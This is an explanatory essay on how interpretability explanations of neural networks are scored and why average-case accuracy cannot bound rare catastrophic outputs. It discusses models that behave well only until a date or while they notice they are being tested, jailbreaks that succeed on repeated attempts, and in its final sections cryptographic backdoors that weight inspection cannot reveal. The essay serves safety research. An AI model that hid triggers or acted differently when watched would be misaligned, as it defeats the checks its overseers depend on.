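# Average-Case Explanations of Neural Networks and the Probability of Rare Catastrophic Outputs

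## What separates explaining typical behavior from estimating rare failures?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Most of the explanations they produce are average-case, meaning that researchers judge them by how well they reproduce the network's behavior on typical inputs. Low probability estimation, a smaller and younger field, tries to estimate the probability of outputs so rare that testing is unlikely to reveal one. The two fields are connected by the question of whether understanding how a network usually works helps us estimate how often it will produce a catastrophic output.

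A neural network is a function, M, that takes an input x and returns an output M(x). For a language model, x is a text and M(x) is what comes next. The behavior of M depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) by which the network multiplies and adds its way from input to output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones and adjusts them, step by step, to lower a loss, which is a number measuring how bad the output on a given input is. A language model's loss is high when it gave little probability to the word that actually followed. What training lowers is the expected loss,

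L(M) = E_{x∼D}[loss(M, x)],

the average over inputs drawn from an input distribution D. An input that turns up once in a billion draws therefore counts for one billionth of the average. The model could do its very worst there and training would have almost no reason to change it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, trace the rare bad outputs of large language models to this averaging.

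Researchers mostly evaluate explanations of networks by averaging in the same way. A mechanistic explanation usually describes features and circuits. Features are patterns of internal activity that go with something recognizable in the input, such as an open bracket or a sentence in French. Circuits are groups of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carry out a step of the computation, such as raising the probability of a closing bracket after an open one. Researchers compare the explanation with the network on a sample of inputs from D, using one of several scores, so a feature that matters only on inputs outside the sample doesn't affect the result.

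*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the task of estimating rare failures with an AI engineering assistant that takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). It was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Users want help with all sorts of projects, but they never want a suggestion that leads to large-scale harm, such as a plan that creates a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behavior that must never happen in the real world. By that standard, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic, while destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic.

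Suppose further that there is a catastrophe detector C, a function that returns 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. (That somebody can build a usable one is a large assumption.) If C were cheap, the assistant's owners could run it on every suggestion and block the bad ones. ARC supposes that this costs too much, and adds that in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback, blocking the output might itself be catastrophic. So the owners have to know beforehand how likely the assistant is to trigger the detector:

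P_{x∼D}(C(M(x)) = 1).

When this number is too small to measure by ordinary sampling, it is a tail probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gave the name "low probability estimation" to the problem of estimating it efficiently for a given M, D and C.

### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes back

A language model's answer depends on two random steps. First, a prompt is drawn from D. Then the model, in ordinary use, samples its words from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates these steps for AI agents by drawing a task and then an attempt at that task. Each task has its own success rate, and the overall rate is the average of these, weighted by how often each task is requested.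 In the paper's example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of requests and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the rest. The overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which matches neither task's success rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the rate at which the model gives a harmful output when sent that prompt. The tail probability is the average elicitation probability over D. The paper found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. Even some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that the model refuses on most tries will produce usable instructions if sent often enough.

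Models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose two engineering assistants each have a tail probability of one in a million. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe on every prompt. The second fails every time on one prompt in a million and is safe on the rest. If a tester uses a million runs to try 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% for the first assistant but only 0.1% for the second, because the runs cover so few prompts. If the tester instead runs a million different prompts once each, the chance is 63% for both.

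Wu and Hilton remove the second kind of chance by always taking the model's top-scoring token (a token is a word or piece of a word), which makes M deterministic. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same research, Hilton (2025) treats this choice as mostly a matter of notation, since one can attach random bits to the input and count them as part of D. The single formula above then covers both kinds of chance. The sampling-error formulas below assume that every run draws a new prompt and new random bits.

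*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The benchmark also has a stricter score, under which a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). On this score, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

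The stricter score builds on pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this measure. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. A model that succeeds in three of four attempts therefore scores 75% on single attempts and zero on pass^4.

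A model that was right 97% of the time, independently on every attempt, would get all sixteen attempts at a family (four variants, four tries each) right only 61% of the time. The top models' 86% is well above that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families that they repeatedly get wrong. The test also favors such families by design, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong at least once in four tries. The percentages therefore describe a selected set of easy questions, not everyday use. Still, a 3% error rate is enormous by tail-risk standards, and a few hundred attempts will reveal it. Failures are harder to estimate when even a few hundred million attempts might not reveal them.

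### What a million clean runs can prove

The obvious way to estimate a probability p is Monte Carlo sampling. Draw N inputs from D, run the model on each, count how often the detector returns 1, and divide by N. The estimate is right on average. Its variance is p(1 − p)/N, the standard result that Milletarì and Kundu use for repeated runs of a task. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the typical error relative to the quantity itself:

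relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p.

When failures are rare, the relative error in an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of failures in N independent samples that each fail with probability p. The error is about 10% when Np is 100 and about 100% when Np is 1.

Now let p = 10⁻⁹ and N = one million. Then Np is 0.001 and the relative error is about 32, so the typical error is about 32 times as large as p itself. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the tester sees no failures and reports zero. In the remaining case, the tester sees one failure and reports a rate of one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100 billion runs. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ with this kind of sample, because the estimate is almost always zero for both. A model that handles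 a billion queries a day would fail about once every ten days at the first rate and about once every 270 million years at the second.

Seeing no failures in N runs still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 2.996/N, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/N. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that did not show up in a trial. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that there may still be a risk when no events are detected.

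Applied to the engineering assistant, with a true p of 10⁻⁹ and a billion queries a day, the rule gives the following.

| Test runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day the bound still allows | Chance that a test this size would have caught a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 | 63% |
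| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 95% |

After release, the assistant that almost certainly passed a million-run test will fail catastrophically once a day on average. The chance of at least one such failure is 63% on the first day and 99.9% within the first week. Failures appear because the release is a much larger sample than the test, even though the assistant and its users are the same. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions a day, so the top row of the table is closer to common practice than the bottom one.

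A rich company could run a small model a billion times. But Hilton uses a billion runs only as an example of a budget, and the cases of interest are failures too rare for testing to detect within whatever budget is available. For a behavior that must never happen, a bound of three failures a day is too weak, and making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many runs.

### When the inputs change

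All of this assumes that the test inputs and the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution D, but they seldom do. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and more sampling does not fix it. Milletarì and Kundu note that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

When the input distribution shifts from D to D′, the probability of catastrophe can grow at most K-fold if no input is more than K times as likely under D′ as under D. With a K of 10, a tail probability of 10⁻⁹ rises to at most 10⁻⁸. But K can be arbitrarily large. Suppose somebody posts one of the engineering assistant's catastrophic prompts online, and one query in 10,000 is soon a copy of it. If the assistant fails on that prompt every time, a billion queries a day now lead to 100,000 catastrophes a day instead of one, even though the weights haven't changed. Jailbreaks are the familiar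 example, and Wu and Hilton give this as their reason for caring about inputs that are very rare under the original distribution.

The input distribution can also shift without an attacker. Hilton imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves exactly as its makers want as long as the answer is no. The answer is no on nearly all of today's inputs, but it will be yes on almost all inputs from New Year's Day of 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed the model, but a capable model may detect other details that don't fit and infer that it is being tested.

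Hilton proposes writing down a broad distribution of inputs instead of looking for a single convincing one. The testers do not know who will be president in 2032, so they randomize the name, along with anything else they cannot get right. The distribution may contain a document that the model would believe. That document may be far too rare to appear in any sample, so the testers would use a method for estimating tail probabilities. An estimate well above what chance would explain shows that the dangerous behavior exists, even if nobody can produce an input that triggers it.

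An audience member asked Hilton why a probability estimated on one distribution should be informative about another, more hostile one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train the model on them, has the same weakness, because someone has to think up plausible situations first. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question, because the ratio K is still unknown. Without K, a tail probability on a made-up distribution can't be used to predict how often the model will fail in use. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that adding enough noise to the inputs is sure to cover every catastrophic input that exists, but that most of those catastrophic inputs may be nothing like what a user would ever send.

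## How are explanations of a neural network scored?

Researchers can't run a mechanistic explanation on an input because it is a set of claims, so they build a modified copy of the network that keeps only what the explanation describes. They run the copy and the original on the same sample of inputs and average the difference between the two networks. Common scores differ in what researchers remove, what they put in its place and how they measure the difference.

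### Loss recovered

For every token it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the dictionary captures what the model uses, the model should still work with the rewritten activations. To check, researchers splice the reconstruction into one layer, let the later layers run as usual and measure the loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula:

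loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Each L is an average over the tokens of an evaluation dataset. L_ablated is the loss after researchers replace the layer's activations with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a dictionary that always returns zeros scores 0%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which still uses the score, notes that it is negative when a reconstruction raises the loss more than zeros would.

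Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in nats. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 nats, the ablated loss is 10 and the spliced loss is 2.8. Splicing then raises the loss by 0.3 nats, whereas ablation raises it by 7.5, so the dictionary recovers 96% of the loss.

Suppose the spliced model also makes an extra error of 20 nats on one token in ten million. This divides the probability of the right token by 485 million, which would turn a 50% chance into one in a billion. But it adds only 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the average, so the score falls from 96% to 95.99997%, and only if the evaluation data contain such a token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the effect of splicing in nine models, using about 18,000 predictions for each. A sample of that size has roughly a 0.2% chance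 of including a one-in-ten-million token.

The score also doesn't show how the 0.3 nats are spread across tokens. The spliced model would score 96% whether it was slightly worse than the original on every token, or matched it on 98.5% of tokens and was 20 nats worse on the other 1.5%.

A more familiar complaint is that the score makes a dictionary look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer damages a model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. If zeroing had raised the loss to only 5 nats in the example, the same splice would have scored 88%. OpenAI researchers, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), spliced a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% by this measure. Yet the resulting loss was typical of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated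 that the best dictionaries of the time usually did at least that much damage. In the replies, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the concern but pointed out that converting the loss into compute is difficult, because it requires a good curve of loss against compute for the model. Nanda preferred to report the plain change in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports this change, which for standard autoencoders ranges from 0.08 nats for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B.

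These alternatives fix the baseline, but they still start from the average loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, because small improvements in that trade-off don't reliably make the features more useful for other interpretability work.

### Circuits and causal scrubbing

A circuit explanation says that a small part of the network does a particular task. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect objects. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a ring to somebody, the model should continue with "Mary". To test the circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, often by swapping in activations from a "corrupted" prompt with other names. They then compare logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If LD is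 the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (LD_circuit − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where "clean" means the intact model on the original prompt. If the clean difference is 4, the corrupted difference 0 and the circuit's difference 3.6, the circuit is 90% faithful. As *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* notes for the same ratio applied to single components, the answer depends on the method of ablation and on the choice of prompts.

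Averaging can hide more error here than it does with loss recovered. If researchers average the logit differences over all prompts before dividing, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit whose difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would score 100%. A circuit can also score well even if some of its parts matter little. *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) ran statistical tests on published circuits and found that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

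Causal scrubbing, which the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests more detailed explanations. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain unit records only whether a bracket is open. Then its activation on one text with an open bracket should be as good as its activation on any other. The algorithm makes swaps of this kind throughout the network. A part that the hypothesis treats as relevant gets its activation from a random input that matches in the relevant respect, and a part that it treats as irrelevant gets one from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the expected loss stays the same. The score is

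(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

where L_shuffled is the loss after researchers shuffle the model's outputs among the inputs. All three losses are averages over the input distribution D, so a scrubbed network that does better than the original on some inputs can make up for doing much worse on others.

Geiger (2025) has since brought circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders into one mathematical framework that precisely defines what it means for an explanation to be partly faithful, and therefore what a partial score means. The framework doesn't change which inputs researchers sample.

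### Replacement models

Anthropic's attribution-graph research of 2025 replaced part of every layer at once. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* describes a replacement model in which a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder, stands in for the original's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token separately. Researchers follow the computation through this replacement on a prompt of interest and draw the steps as an attribution graph. One way to score a replacement model R is to count how often its most likely next token is the same as the original model's:

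agreement = E_{x∼D}[1 if R and M have the same top token on x, otherwise 0]

In Anthropic's paper, the largest replacement model matched the original model's output on 50% of prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 98.2% of the loss recovered for GPT-4, because the two measure different things. The GPT-4 result came from a splice at a single layer, and Bushnaq had warned that replacing several layers at once could do more damage.

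Each prompt counts equally in this average, and only the top token matters. If the original gives a dangerous token a probability of 1% and the replacement gives it none, the agreement score doesn't change, though a user who samples from the original will see that token about once in a hundred tries. Some evidence suggests that less likely tokens are also harder to explain. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a model, at each size, that best reproduces the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough for the most likely tokens, but reproducing the rest of the distribution took more of the network.

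### Testing on the worst inputs

Researchers can also look at an explanation's worst cases instead of its average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which each of three published circuits departed furthest from the full model. Two were the indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit, both from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The third, the docstring circuit, comes from a four-layer model and names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

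For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. On every pair they computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. This is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It is never negative, so errors on different pairs can't cancel. They also ran a less demanding version with a million pairs matched as in the original studies. For example, the corrupted version of a sentence about Mary and John keeps the same place and object.

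| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | any | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

On matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit has a mean divergence of 0.59, but its worst-case divergence is 15 times as large, 15 standard deviations above the mean. The inputs that cause such large divergences look harmless. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to somebody, and the model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob".

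With free pairing, six of the ten worst cases for this circuit involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. That can't be the whole explanation, since the other four cases involve a basketball. In two of the ten cases, the circuit still ranked the right name first, so a large divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

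The greater-than circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases with free pairing. The worst cases were also predictable. They pair a prompt that has a late year such as 1694, which leaves few permissible answers, with a corrupted prompt that has an early year such as 1601, which leaves many.

"Worst" here means worst in the sample. The paper works out how many independent samples a tester needs to put an upper bound on a given percentile of the divergence. With a small safety margin, 1,049 samples are enough for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, and 31,236 are enough for the 99.9th at 99.9% confidence. The million freely paired cases reuse the same 1,000 clean prompts, so the paper counts them as only 1,000 independent samples. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 prompts would have about a 10% chance of appearing among those 1,000.

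### Counting the neurons that make sense

Another approach is to count how many parts of a network researchers understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported such a count for neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure.

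The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research from Anthropic's fellowship program, describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap judge by output, and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

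Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If the 90% figure is right, the 2–4% of poles that nobody yet understands would be about 65,000 to 130,000. There is no evidence that these poles do anything dangerous. But a count of poles can't rule it out, because a pole that fires on one text in a billion counts the same as one that fires constantly, regardless of how much each affects the output.

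The understood poles also leave part of the model's behavior unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, studied another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. On an original loss of 2.5 nats, that would be about 0.07 nats, or 36,000 times what the rare 20-nat error adds to the average. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron examined, and a second model used the descriptions to simulate the neurons. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The descriptions are most precise for the strongest firings, which the model also depends on most. That is a good result for explaining typical behavior, but the paper also reports a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado"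 mode, and the label "one main job" could easily omit such a mode.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the limit, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore need to cover more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easier to read. The same group plans to test the 90% figure itself.

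### What partial explanations are good for

Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, thinks the method is worth pursuing despite its serious limits. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that no current approach will give high reliability against a superintelligent system, where high reliability means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers can find evidence that a model contains a mechanism for deception, but failing to find one proves little, because they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. Models also seem to have a long tail of odd rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception lie in the cleaner part of the model, but isn't sure. According to a 2025 summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda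 thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Nanda argues for continuing interpretability research because black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, has equally deep problems. For example, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Interpretability tools can help without completely explaining a model. They fail in different ways from black-box tests, so they can catch some of what the tests miss, even if they are no more accurate. Simple detectors trained on a model's activations use little enough compute to run all the time, and can flag cases for a slower check that uses more. When a model does something strange, such as putting a vulnerability into important code, researchers can look inside it for possible explanations and then test them by other means.

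There is now some evidence that partial explanations work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Some of these were backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input, so a partial explanation can help find a behavior that ordinary prompts would seldom set off. The audit was easier because the behaviors had been planted deliberately and the auditor had a clean version of the model for comparison.

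A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might hide a deceptive circuit. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda doubted that the parts now called "understood" are understood well enough. A dictionary's reconstruction may carry information that its labels don't mention, for instance in the exact strength of each feature, and pieces that make sense individually may do something unexpected together. Nanda's main objection was that nobody knows how to get to 99.9%. With the GPT-4 dictionary, for example, replacing the activations at just one layer with their explained part made the model worse by as much as losing 90% of its pretraining compute would.

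## Can an explanation that is accurate on average bound a rare output?

Suppose researchers did reach 99.9%. Let E be the simplified model that their explanation implies, which they can run on any input. Let δ be the probability, over inputs x drawn from D, that the catastrophe detector C returns different values for M's output and E's output on x. If the explanation is right about C on 99.9% of inputs, δ is 10⁻³.

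If M's output on an input is catastrophic, then either E's output is catastrophic too or the detector's two values differ. Therefore

P(C(M(x)) = 1) ≤ P(C(E(x)) = 1) + δ.

The same argument works with M and E swapped, so their tail probabilities differ by at most δ.

Suppose E is simple enough for researchers to be sure that it never triggers the detector. They can then conclude only that M's tail probability is at most 10⁻³, which allows a million failures a day at a billion queries a day. M could reach that bound, because M may be catastrophic and E harmless on every input where they disagree. To guarantee no more than one failure a day on average, E would have to be right about C on 99.9999999% of inputs.

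M's tail probability can exceed E's only because of catastrophes that E misses, so an explanation that predicts too many catastrophes rather than too few can give a much better bound. Suppose E triggers the detector on only one input in a million, and these include every input on which M triggers it. Then M's tail probability is at most 10⁻⁶, even if E predicts the rest of M's behavior poorly. High average accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a good bound.

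### Small average divergence

Researchers more often compare the probabilities that M and E give to each answer y. The KL divergence on a prompt x is

KL(x) = Σ_y M(y|x) ln(M(y|x) / E(y|x)),

which is the extra log loss from using E to predict text that M writes. Suppose its average over D is 0.01 nats, and E gives a catastrophe a probability of q = 10⁻¹². How large can M's probability, p, be?

Sorting all prompts and answers into two groups, catastrophic and harmless, can't increase the divergence, because it only discards detail that might tell the models apart. The divergence between the two remaining yes-or-no distributions is therefore at most 0.01:

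p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.01.

At p = 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, the first term is about 0.0105 and the second about −0.0005, so their sum is about 0.01, the maximum allowed. M could therefore produce a catastrophe about five times in 10,000 queries. At a billion queries a day, E predicts about one catastrophe every three years, while the bound allows M about half a million a day.

Pinsker's inequality, the usual shortcut from KL divergence to probabilities, gives a much weaker bound. It limits the difference between p and q to √(0.01/2), or about 0.07, which would allow 70 million failures a day. The calculation with two groups gives a tighter bound because it depends on how small q is, but only logarithmically. If E assigned the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 10⁻¹², the bound on p would fall only to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ with q at 10⁻¹² would require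 an average divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats.

The 0.01 nats also has to cover the whole answer, whereas researchers usually report averages per token. Divergences add up along an answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats, and the bound on p rises to 20%. Current explanations aren't that close even per token: splicing a standard sparse autoencoder into Gemma-2-9B raised the loss by 0.08 nats. (That is the loss on existing text, which equals the KL divergence only if the text comes from M itself.)

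The Alignment Research Center ran into this problem in its proposal for estimating tail risk, which models the activations at each layer by minimizing a KL divergence. In principle, researchers could calculate this divergence analytically and so include events that no sample contains, but it would still be an average. A "lethality" feature might be very useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe and almost useless for describing typical inputs, so minimizing the divergence gives little reason to include it in the model. The center would like a loss function that is more sensitive to the differences that affect catastrophes, and lists defining one as a major open question.

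### Measuring the disagreement by sampling

So far we have treated δ as known, but in practice researchers would probably estimate it by running M and E on N inputs and comparing the detector's values. If the values agree every time, then by the rule of three, δ is below 3/N with 95% confidence, and M's tail probability is below q + 3/N. But if M never triggers the detector in those N runs, the same rule bounds its tail probability by 3/N without any explanation. With a million runs, both methods allow about 3,000 failures a day, and the bound that uses E is slightly looser because it adds q.

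Sampling the KL divergence has the same weakness. Like the rare 20-nat error in the loss-recovered example, a large divergence on one prompt in a billion barely changes the average and will almost certainly be missing from a sample of a million.

When failures are common, an explanation can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate their rate. Suppose researchers can calculate that E fails on exactly one input in 1,000, and M and E agree on all of a million test inputs. M's failure rate is then within 3 × 10⁻⁶ of 10⁻³. Counting M's failures in the same million runs would leave a margin of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times as wide. The advantage disappears for failures too rare to turn up in the sample. To bound those, researchers need evidence about δ that doesn't come from sampled runs, such as an argument based on M's weights.

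### One secret input

A small δ on D may not stay small when the inputs change. If a shift makes no input more than K times as likely, it can raise the disagreement to at most Kδ. With δ at 10⁻³, a K of 10 gives a bound of 1%, and a K of 1,000 gives an uninformative bound of 100%. Ordinary use can produce a K of 1,000 without an attacker. If one query in 1,000 on D is about chemistry, a customer who asks only about chemistry creates a shift of that size. The explanation could be wrong on all of that customer's queries and still be right 99.9% of the time on D.

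In an extreme case, M and E differ on just one input. Let E be a safe model whose inputs are strings of 64 bits, each written as +1 or −1, and let s be a secret string. M is E with one added neuron, which multiplies each input bit by the matching bit of s, sums the products, subtracts 63, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. On s the sum is 64, so the neuron outputs 1. On any other string the sum is at most 62, so the neuron outputs 0. M is wired to give a catastrophic answer whenever this neuron is active, and otherwise answers as E does.

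If D makes all strings equally likely, δ is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. At a billion random queries a day, M would fail about once every 50 million years. Loss recovered, faithfulness and top-token agreement would all be practically perfect on D, and the bound on M's tail probability is excellent and correct. But anyone who knows s can make M fail every time. For a user who sends only s, K is 2⁶⁴ and Kδ is 1.

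A researcher with the weights could still find this particular change, because the signs of the new neuron's weights reveal s. Cryptographers have studied whether somebody could hide such a change even from people who have the weights.

### Backdoors hidden from people who have the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the classifier on ordinary applications.

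Their simplest backdoor is a checksum. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups, and the backdoor checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match a secret pattern, the backdoor sets the output. With n = 64, the chance that a given application matches a randomly chosen pattern is 2⁻⁶⁴, the same as for the secret string. But the trainer doesn't need to send one particular string, because changing the signs of at most 64 coordinates makes any application match. Someone who inspects the network can find the checksum and alter applications in the same way.

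A stronger version uses digital signatures. The network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and uses a built-in public key to check whether they match. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, nobody without the private key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, including someone who has the altered model's weights. Most cryptographers believe that such functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, do exist. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature checker, so an interpretability researcher who found one inside a loan classifier would have good reason to reject the model, even though testing would not reveal the problem.

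They also constructed backdoors that inspecting the weights would not reveal. One is for random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the right data, but draws the "random" weights from a rigged distribution containing a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input flips the sign of every feature in the hidden layer, and so flips the classification. Telling the rigged weights from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible and use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar backdoor for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers in the hidden layer with zero, relies on the difficulty of finding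 a faint pattern planted in random data.

This result limits every efficient method of reading weights, including methods not yet invented. An efficient method that gave noticeably different results for the rigged and honest networks could be used to tell them apart, which the proof rules out. Backdoored inputs must have a vanishing probability under D, so the same estimate can be right for both networks there. On a distribution that contains backdoored inputs, the right answers differ, so an efficient method, which must give both networks nearly the same estimate, will be wrong about at least one of them.

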